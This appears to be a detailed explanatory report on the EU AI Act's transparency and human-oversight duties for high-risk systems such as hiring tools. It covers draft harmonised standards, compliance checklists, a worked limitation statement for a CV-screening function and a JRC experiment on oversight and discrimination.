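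"When appropriate" is harder to defend in part (v). Performance for different groups of people is irrelevant for a system that inspects welds, but it is hard to imagine when that information would not be appropriate for one that ranks job applicants, since discrimination is among the main dangers. Annex IV's passage on accuracy for specific groups does not contain the words "when appropriate", and a provider that has calculated the figures for its file will find it difficult to explain why its customers should not have them.

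The provider can also influence its duties by how it defines the intended purpose. Both Article 13 and Annex IV refer to groups on whom the provider *intends* the system to be used. If the Lyon company declares that its tool is only for CVs written in French, translated CVs fall outside the intended purpose, and the company arguably no longer has to report accuracy for applicants who submit them. It must still warn about foreseeable misuse that may put fundamental rights at risk. But a supermarket chain that receives translated CVs every week could be told only not to use the tool on them, without learning how accurate it is when they are used.

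Finally, providers have to balance completeness against concision. A provider that fears liability has an incentive to list every conceivable weakness, but a recruiter faced with ninety warnings may read none of them. A short manual, however, can leave out the warning that matters. Schnurr notes that the Act specifies the type of information but not the level of detail. He infers an abstract standard that the information should be enough for deployers to use the system correctly, interpret its output and fulfil their own duties. A European standard on transparency, which VDE lists as the draft prEN 18229-2, may make this more concrete.

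### Counting the requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, tried to measure how much of the high-risk rules concerns risks specific to AI. They split Articles 8 to 15 into individual obligations, following an international standard for engineering requirements and using words such as "shall" to separate them. This produced 111 candidates. They removed 24, including permissions, duties of the Commission and introductory phrases, which left 87 requirements.

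Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research independently classified each of the 87 requirements by whether it addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data, imposed a process, or required a document. Raters could add a second label, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the final category. In total, 27 requirements addressed AI-specific risk sources, 40 imposed processes and 20 required documents. Of the 16 requirements from Article 13, only two addressed AI-specific risk sources, and the other 14 required documents.

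The 14 documentation requirements include more than formalities. Under this scheme, a duty to describe a risk can count as a documentation requirement because it tells the provider what to write. The 14 include most of the items discussed above, as well as the duty to give contact details, which has nothing to do with AI.

It is also unclear which two requirements the count singles out. Schnitzer and colleagues describe them as the duties to disclose foreseeable circumstances in which the system may pose risks and to communicate limitations that could contribute to misuse or over-reliance. But their final list links none of its 40 risk sources to Article 13(3)(b)(ii) or (iii), where one would expect to find those duties, and links three to the design duty in Article 13(1).

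The raters agreed reasonably well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was lowest for the AI-specific category, at 0.61. All four raters work at the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers might classify the requirements differently. The analysis uses the Act as originally published, and the Digital Omnibus has since moved one paragraph out of Article 10. That would change the totals slightly but not the count for Article 13.

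None of the 18 requirements in Article 9 names a risk source specific to AI. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act deliberately leaves it to providers to identify those sources. They also found no requirement that explicitly addresses distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system processes in use come to differ from its training data. A hiring tool trained before a profession changed its qualifications would have this problem. The Lyon company must look for it under its general duty to find foreseeable risks, but no item in Article 13 explicitly mentions it.

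### Simplified files and how long providers keep them

Smaller providers may present the information required by Annex IV in a simplified way. The original Act allowed this for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. The Digital Omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. The European Commission must create a simplified form. Companies that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

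Since most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, the simplified form could shape a large share of all technical documentation. Article 11 lets these providers supply the required elements in a simpler way but does not exempt them from any. How much detail they must give on tests and limitations will depend on the form, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. The instructions for use have no simplified version, so the supermarket chain is entitled to the same information from a start-up as from a multinational.

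Products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, need only one file, containing what both the AI Act and the product law require. The AI Act's share of that file may shrink, because a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where the product law already provides equivalent or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, but instructions for some products could follow the product law's list instead of parts of Article 13.

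Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, regardless of how long it stays in use. If an employer were still using a version of a hiring tool in its twelfth year, the provider might no longer have to keep the test reports for that version.

### Who checks the file before sale

Because the Lyon company assesses its own tool, it alone decides which groups to test, what counts as an acceptable result and which findings its customers need. No one else has to compare the signed test reports with the instructions unless an authority asks for the file. The authority can then fine a provider that supplies misleading information.

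Products follow the assessment procedure in the legislation that covers them. If that procedure involves a notified body, the amended Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment, so someone outside the company examines the description of the system's limitations before the product goes on sale.

This is less common than the definition of high-risk products suggests. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, and recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that adding a high-risk AI system does not remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted as a substitute, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system that falls under both annexes follows the product procedure.

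An outside assessor could also miss a limitation. It can check whether the instructions match the test reports, but if the Lyon company had never tested translated CVs, there would be no report to compare, and the assessor would have to notice that the test was missing.

### What the public can read

The EU database of high-risk systems generally contains their instructions for use, but it does not contain their technical documentation. Annex VIII, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to submit electronic instructions for use and a copy of the declaration of conformity. The Digital Omnibus left this list unchanged.

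The woman whom the tool ranked 212th could therefore look up its instructions if she knew which tool the supermarket chain had used. The instructions would be written for personnel departments, but they should include the declared accuracy and the circumstances known to reduce it. Journalists, researchers and competing companies could read them too. That may make providers more careful about the accuracy they claim, but also vaguer about weaknesses, since rivals and the lawyers of rejected applicants could read a frank list.

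Different rules apply to biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, providers register law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems in a secure, non-public section of the database. They submit less information and do not include the instructions for use. If officials use such a system to help assess an asylum application, the applicant cannot look up where the system is known to fail.

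## Standards for documentation and a worked limitation statement

A technical standard could narrow the choices that Article 13 leaves to providers, for instance by requiring them to report an error rate for every group they have tested. The European standard on transparency is still a draft. Until it is finished, providers preparing for December 2027 have the text of the Act, some general guidance and a few academic checklists.

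### How a harmonised standard works

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, which states the legal requirements the standard should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and some of their neighbours. It issued the request in May 2023 and amended it in January 2025, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and accuracy.

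JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not help write the drafts.

The committee then submits the draft to a public enquiry. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote and send comments. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, can also comment. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows before publication.

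A published standard has legal effect under the Act only after the European Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity". If an authority thought the Lyon company's instructions were too vague, it would have to prove that they broke the law, whereas without the presumption the company would have to show that they complied.

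The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Every candidate standard therefore needs an annex, Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. If the annex listed the duty to declare accuracy but omitted the duty to report performance for specific groups, a provider that followed the whole standard would still have no presumption of conformity with the second duty.

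Existing international standards do not always fit the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. That standard, EN 18286, is further along than the others. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the British standards body BSI published the UK edition in July (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*).

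### The draft standard on transparency

The most important standard for Article 13 is prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it under the title "Transparency". It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector, and is mainly intended for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service.

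A search for the number also returns listings that describe a different document, because JTC 21 has rearranged the series at least twice. In November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), Part 1 covered transparency, logging and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by March 2026 the Serbian standards institute had registered a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". Now Part 1 covers logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), combines the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about the current subject, transparency.

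The same entry lists a draft of Part 2 with the edition date January 2027, which is the latest sign of progress. DIN dated its edition of Part 3 September 2026 but published it on 7 August, with comments due by 7 October. If it does the same with Part 2, the German enquiry is opening about now and will run until early February. Part 1 reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), so Part 2, on transparency, is the last of the three to get there.

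The standard may not be ready in time. EN 18286 took about six months from the end of its enquiry to publication in Britain. At that speed, the transparency standard would appear in the late summer of 2027, leaving the European Commission three or four months to review and cite it before the rules for hiring tools start on 2 December. This projection is based on one case, and EN 18286 may have been easier to finish. Even on this schedule, the Lyon company would have to write most of its instructions before it knew the standard's final text.

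### The decision to speed up drafting

Drafting was late from the start. In 2024 the Commission's research centre, the JRC, put the delays down to the difficulty of agreeing on what the standards should cover. In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures, aimed at having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. It made two main changes:

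- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments.
- If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Two weeks earlier, the technical board had also stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC reported.

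The law firm CMS reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that several members of the drafting committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. It says the accelerated drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was hardest to reach. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan meant to take the members' concerns into account.

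Outsiders can hardly judge who was right, because the committee works largely in private. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the process. The Commission had told the complainant that it could not share JTC 21's minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. In May 2026 the Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's cooperation but wrote that important issues remained, particularly the transparency of standard-setting.

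The treatment of comments is the most worrying part of the package. Suppose the draft transparency standard let providers name a weakness without giving its size, and an equality body pointed this out during the enquiry. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text unchanged and leave the point for the second version. The Commission would then have to either cite a standard with a known gap or refuse and have no standard to cite as the start date approached.

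There was reason to hurry, because the lack of a standard hurts a small provider more than it hurts a multinational with its own lawyers. But the shortcut did not produce the transparency standard by the end of 2026.

### Two documents that providers can use now

EN ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is an international standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted unchanged as a European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) describes it as a taxonomy of "information elements", the kinds of facts someone might need about an AI system. The aim is for suppliers, customers, auditors and regulators to use the same words for the same things.

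The taxonomy has four levels: the context in which a system operates, the system itself, the model inside it and the datasets. The system level is closest to Article 13. It has separate headings for intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses. The Lyon company could enter "ranks applicants for shop management jobs" under intended purposes and "do not use for lorry drivers" under precluded uses. The dataset level has a heading for biases and limitations in the data, such as a shortage of CVs translated from Arabic.

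Some headings go beyond Article 13. One covers comparisons with alternative systems, which would let a supermarket chain see whether the tool makes fewer mistakes than its current software. However, the introduction only mentions that a system's performance can change as its data change, and leaves detailed analysis of that problem to other standards.

The taxonomy supplies headings and definitions but sets no minimum for what goes under them, so a provider could enter either a precise warning or an uninformative one under "functional limitations". Its adoption as a European standard does not create a presumption of conformity, which depends on citation in the Official Journal. The taxonomy was partly meant as a basis for more specific standards, and prEN 18229-2 could be one.

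The second document is DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528), a German national specification published in August 2026. It is 78 pages long, in English and free, whereas DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on human oversight. Following the specification gives no presumption of conformity.

The method consists of eight guiding questions. The headings in DIN's table of contents are short, but they are easy to apply to the hiring tool and its difficulty with translated CVs:

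| Guiding question | A possible answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| What content? | The tool is less accurate for translated CVs |
| Why? | So that recruiters do not rely on a low rank |
| Which impact? | Fewer suitable people lose their chance of an interview |
| Who from? | The Lyon company |
| Who to? | Recruiters at the supermarket chain |
| How? | In the manual, and as a mark beside the applicant's name |
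| When? | Before purchase, and whenever a translated CV arrives |
| Which context? | Hiring for shops in France |

One worked example in the specification sorts the Article 13 items under the first question. Others cover a dermatology app and a system that recommends supply decisions. The questions "how" and "when" may be the most useful, because a provider working only from Article 13(3) could put every warning in a manual that the recruiter read once, a year ago, whereas a mark beside the name shows the warning when the recruiter needs it.

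### Turning the articles into questions and tests

Researchers have tried to break the legal text into pieces that an engineer can act on. The most detailed attempt for hiring is HR-RAI, a list of questions published in November in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in Pisa wrote the list with software developers and compliance staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They assumed a recruitment system that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

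The checklist divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 items, each with between 1 and 22 questions, for a total of 488. Developers answer with evidence, and the compliance team uses the answers to judge whether the system satisfies each item. One question covers which languages the system supports, how it translates CVs and how the provider checked translation quality. To answer it honestly, a provider would have to consider CVs translated from Arabic.

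Question 13.3.b.18, the closest to the subject of limitations, covers whether the instructions describe the characteristics, capabilities and limitations of the input data and of the data used for validation and testing. Punzi and colleagues suggest, as possible evidence, a description of the expected input and its known limitations, and of the languages and demographic groups that the test data cover. If the language model is closed, the provider may be unable to answer some of the other questions.

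The list is useful as a reminder. But a provider could answer yes to question 13.3.b.18 after writing only one bland sentence, and nobody has yet tested whether the questions lead to better instructions. Punzi and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work.

A second approach starts from what an assessor would check. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split each heading into smaller requirements and drew on standards, audit manuals and scientific papers to find ways to check each one.

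It then classified every method by type and target. A "control" examines a process or a document, while a "test" measures how a system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

Transparency has eight methods, of which two are tests and six are controls. Both tests concern explanations of individual outputs. One checks that the system gives understandable explanations, and the other checks for images that highlight the parts of an input that mattered. Two of the controls cover limitations. "Disclaimers" checks whether the provider openly discloses limitations and assumptions, and "Risk communication" checks whether the system communicates known risks and uncertainties.

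Neither control involves comparing the disclosure with a measurement. An assessor who used only the transparency methods could mark a control as met after finding a disclaimer. Elsewhere, the mapping includes a test of the performance evidence in the technical documentation and another of fairness across protected groups. An assessor could compare those results with the disclaimer, but the mapping has no method for doing so.

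Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with software that the Swedish lorry maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. The example shows how an assessor would fill in the table for a real product, but it does not test whether the method finds faults that other methods miss. The work with Scania was ongoing when the paper appeared.

The third approach automates the first step. TERE4AI is an open-source tool that stores the amended Act as a network of linked provisions. It reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system. Once a person has confirmed those facts, it uses fixed rules to determine the risk class. A language model then writes requirements for that system, each citing the provisions it is based on, and a second model from another developer checks them.

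In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) ran it on two public projects: a tool that ranks CVs and one that outlines organs and other structures in medical scans. It generated 126 requirements for the first and 124 for the second. Five specialists in AI ethics then rated a random sample of 37 of these requirements, all from Articles 9 to 15, on a scale from 1 to 5.

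A majority gave all 37 requirements at least 4 for correctness and completeness, and gave 35 of them at least 4 for clarity. A majority also judged 36 to be specific to the system. The two requirements that fell short on clarity both came from Article 13 and were the longest in the sample, at 297 and 353 words, because the tool had packed many duties into each. One specialist advised splitting such items into parts that can be checked separately.

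These results are less impressive than they look. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5, so the ratings could not be used to separate good requirements from mediocre ones. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure read like Fleiss' kappa, was −0.13 for correctness, slightly worse than chance. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had recruited the specialists, who were not lawyers, through their own network. They left a sixth specialist, who returned only part of the ratings, out of the main results. That specialist scored 9 of 17 requirements below 4 for clarity. The raters also could not mark the tool down for a duty it had missed.

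The documentation gave little detail. Of the 44 facts TERE4AI looks for about a system, it could not establish 38 for the CV tool and 39 for the medical tool. Three specialists agreed with the medical tool's high-risk classification, one thought the system was prohibited, and one could not tell.

The three projects also divide the law differently. Punzi and colleagues list 94 items, Buscemi and colleagues use eleven headings, and TERE4AI produced 126 requirements for one small hiring tool, though it drew on 24 articles rather than seven. A harmonised standard would at least give everyone the same list, and it would be more useful if it also included an example of an adequate answer.

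### A limitation statement for a CV-screening tool

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the Lyon company adds a screening function that rejects some applicants before a recruiter reads their CVs. The company tests the function on 6,000 people whom recruiters have judged qualified. The function wrongly rejects 480 of them (8%), including 49 of the 350 with long career gaps (14%).

The company tries to fix the problem, as Article 9 requires, and cannot remove it entirely. It now has to tell its customers. A cautious lawyer might propose this sentence:

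> The system may be less accurate for some users.

The sentence is true and almost useless. The users of the tool are recruiters, so it does not even refer to the right people. A supermarket chain would not know which applicants to look out for, how many of them the tool gets wrong or what to do about it. A more helpful version could read as follows:

> **Applicants with long career gaps (illustration)**
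>
> The tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants more often if their CV shows a gap of 24 months or more between jobs. The provider tested it on 6,000 applicants for shop and office jobs in France, all of whom two recruiters had independently judged to be qualified. The tool rejected 8% of them overall (480 people) and 14% of the 350 with long gaps (49 people). The true rate for this group probably lies between 10.4% and 17.6% (95% confidence interval). The provider has not tested the tool for other kinds of job. An employer with 60 qualified applicants in this group should expect about 8 wrongful rejections, compared with 5 at the overall rate. Long gaps often result from illness or from caring for children or relatives, so these rejections may lead to unlawful discrimination. The tool marks the CVs of all applicants with long gaps, and a recruiter should read each of these CVs in full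 before the employer sends any rejection. The employer should record each decision that the recruiter changes and report the total to the provider every three months.

The range comes from the normal approximation for a proportion. The standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 350), or about 1.85 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.6 points on either side of 14%. The expected numbers are 60 × 0.14 = 8.4 and 60 × 0.08 = 4.8.

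Most of the statement corresponds to something in Article 13(3), though some of those items apply only "when appropriate":

| Part | Vague version | Specific version | Article 13(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "some users" | A gap of 24 months or more | (b)(ii): circumstances that affect accuracy |
| Size of the effect | "less accurate" | 14%, against 8% overall | (b)(ii): overall accuracy and metric; (b)(v): performance for specific groups |
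| Evidence | None | Who was in the test, for which jobs, and who judged them qualified | (b)(vi): information about test data |
| Uncertainty | "may be" | 10.4% to 17.6% | No express item; (b)(vii), on interpreting the output, is closest |
| Risk to applicants | None | About 8 wrongful rejections among 60, and possible discrimination | (b)(iii): risks to fundamental rights |
| Deployer's action | None | Read every marked CV before rejecting anyone; record changes | (d): human oversight; (f): logs, where relevant |

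The vague version should fail under part (ii), because it does not name the circumstance that lowers accuracy. "Accuracy may be lower for applicants with long career gaps" would name it, but, as with the translated CVs, people could still dispute whether part (v) requires the 14% figure. The transparency standard could settle this in one clause.

It could also require the range, which Article 13(3) does not mention. If the group had contained 50 people instead of 350, the range around the same 14% would have been about 4% to 24%.

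The overall rate of 8% in the specific version includes the people with long gaps. Without them, the rate is 431 out of 5,650, or 7.6%, so the real contrast is slightly larger than the one in the statement. The figure of 8 wrongful rejections is an average over many employers. By chance alone, an employer that has 60 applicants with long gaps could see anywhere from about 3 wrongful rejections to 14.

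If the company had compared dozens of groups and reported only the worst, some of the gap might be due to chance. The gap here is too large for chance to be a likely explanation, but the statement would be better if it included the number of groups tested.

The test also leaves out unqualified applicants, who add to the work of the recommended check. If 200 people with long gaps apply and 60 of them are qualified, the recruiter has to read all 200 CVs to find about 8 qualified people the tool would have missed. A large chain may accept that work, but a shop with one part-time recruiter might reasonably switch the screening function off for this group. The shop can make that decision only if it has these numbers.

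Finally, the figures do not show that career gaps cause the rejections. People with long gaps may also be older, or have less recent qualifications. Punzi and colleagues list "ablation tests", which remove one feature of a CV and measure how the score changes, among the evidence a provider can collect. The Lyon company could run the 350 CVs again with the dates altered to close the gaps. If most of the 49 people then passed, it would know what to fix. If they did not, the warning about career gaps would be about the wrong feature, and the company would have to look for another cause.

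## Human oversight and the knowledge of limits it depends on

A limitation statement protects applicants only if someone acts on it. In the career-gap example, the tool marks the CVs it is most likely to misjudge, and a recruiter is supposed to read each one before the employer sends a rejection. The AI Act calls this human oversight. Article 14 sets out how the provider must design the system to make oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must assign to it. For hiring tools, both apply from 2 December 2027.

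### What the provider must design

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. The recruiter therefore deals with the errors that remain after the Lyon company's testing and repairs.

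Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of measure, which can be used alone or together. The provider can build a measure into the system when technically feasible, for instance by blocking a rejection until someone has opened the marked CV. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread twenty rejections every week. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

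In both cases the provider identifies the measure before the system goes on sale, so the oversight will not cover limits the provider doesn't know about. If the Lyon company never tested translated CVs, its tool will not mark them and its manual will not include an instruction for anyone to read them.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

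| Point | The overseer must be able to | For a recruiter using the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that career gaps lower its accuracy, and notice if it suddenly rejects twice as many people as last month |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Remember that a low score is only an estimate, even at the end of a long day |
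| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Judge whether scores of 70 and 72 differ in any meaningful way |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the tool rejected |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the screening and leave the remaining applications undecided, not rejected |

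The other four abilities depend heavily on the first. A recruiter who does not know where the tool fails has no reason to override one rejection rather than another, and would not know when to stop the tool.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It only requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, and people can know about a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier examine what happens when a law adopts this psychological concept, and find that it is hard to prove that automation bias has influenced a decision. Proving it would require knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

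The provider's documentation states how accurate the system should be, which gives overseers a baseline. But overseers must also protect fundamental rights, and people disagree about what is fair. The Lyon company might define fairness as shortlisting men and women at the same rate, while a recruiter at the supermarket chain thinks equally qualified people should have the same chance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation binds the recruiter. It also concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias.

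### The two-person check for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under a stricter rule in Article 14(5), deployers of these systems may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because the second check may add very little if the second checker can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match. If each checker independently spots 40% of false matches, 60% will get past the first checker but only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) will get past both.

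The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exception may remove the check where people need it most. But the exception is not automatic, and a police force cannot waive the check simply because it is short of staff.

### What the deployer must do

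The first five paragraphs of Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, cover the deployer's obligations. Paragraph 1 requires the supermarket chain to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the tool according to the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to read every marked CV, the chain must organise the work so that they do.

Paragraph 2 requires the chain to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior recruiter who needs a manager's consent for every reversal arguably lacks that authority. The paragraph does not mention time, so a recruiter with 300 files to review in a morning would have to argue that "support" includes enough time to review them.

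Paragraph 3 lets the chain organise its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's measures. Under paragraph 4, to the extent that the chain controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. VDE counts this among the deployer's oversight tasks, which makes sense in hiring, because reviewers can't easily repair the problem afterwards if the chain feeds translated CVs into a tool meant only for CVs written in French.

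Paragraph 5 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions. Banks and other financial institutions can meet this duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. If the chain has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

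The duty to suspend gives deployers an incentive not to look for risks. If a chain counts how often its recruiters reverse the tool's decisions for each group of applicants, it may find a reason to switch the tool off in the middle of the hiring season. Without this count, it may never have "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The general duty to monitor should prevent this, but it refers back to the instructions, which may not call for a count.

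According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process specially protected personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Strict safeguards apply, and the article explicitly creates no obligation to check for such biases.

### AI literacy after the amendment

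Until December 2027, the supermarket chain's only training duty under the Act comes from Article 4. In the amended wording, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The second group could include an agency recruiter whom the chain hires for the Christmas season. The measures must take into account these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people on whom they will use them. A general video about chatbots would therefore be a poor fit for someone who rejects job applicants.

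According to Recital 8 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators softened the duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy because they concluded that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and placed an extra burden on smaller ones in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

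The amendment does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. Article 26(2) requires the person in charge of oversight to *have* the necessary competence and training. From December 2027, a chain could comply with Article 4 by offering a course but would breach Article 26 if it assigned oversight of the hiring tool to a recruiter who had learned nothing from the course.

### The draft standard on human oversight

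The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 could turn these general words into specific requirements. DIN has published the draft's contents list, which shows the subjects it covers but not how strict each requirement is.

The draft starts from risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe", which presumably means the time a person has to respond before harm occurs. It then divides oversight measures into three categories:

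- **Retrospective review**, in which someone checks what the system has already done, such as a weekly sample of rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention**, in which the system asks for attention, for instance by marking a CV.
- **Continuous monitoring**, in which someone watches the system as it works.

Other clauses in the draft deal with issues that Article 14 does not mention, including "overload and conflict", the review of oversight assignments, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The clauses on conditions for measures that deployers implement, and on limits concerning the residual risk, could stop a provider from leaving all the difficult work to its customers. For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on preventing the system from releasing unreviewed matches and on keeping the two reviewers independent.

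The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause could go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness. But both clauses begin on the same page as the next subject, the interpretation of outputs, so the draft has little room for a detailed test protocol.

Such a protocol would be difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective, including whether people remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system and properly understand its limitations. According to the same paper, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement. One practical approach would be to add CVs with deliberately wrong scores to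 a recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter corrects. This would measure the recruiter's behaviour, which matters more to applicants than the recruiter's awareness does.

The German comment period on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the vote, so the text remains a draft. Meanwhile, the quality management standard, EN 18286, has become the first standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, about nine months after its enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready in early July 2027, five months before the rules for hiring tools start. A failed vote or a long list of comments could easily take up those five months.

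Until the standards arrive, providers can use the practical recommendations in the human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The agency planned to update the guide once the Digital Omnibus was adopted. An international guidance document, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The comment period for the draft listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) ended in February 2026.

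### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The study began in February 2023 with 528 members of the public acting as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a small loan and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

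That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers also told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and assured the fair group that it would not.

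The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair AI no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. Those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. Reviewers can evidently disregard a system's advice much of the time and still pass on its bias.

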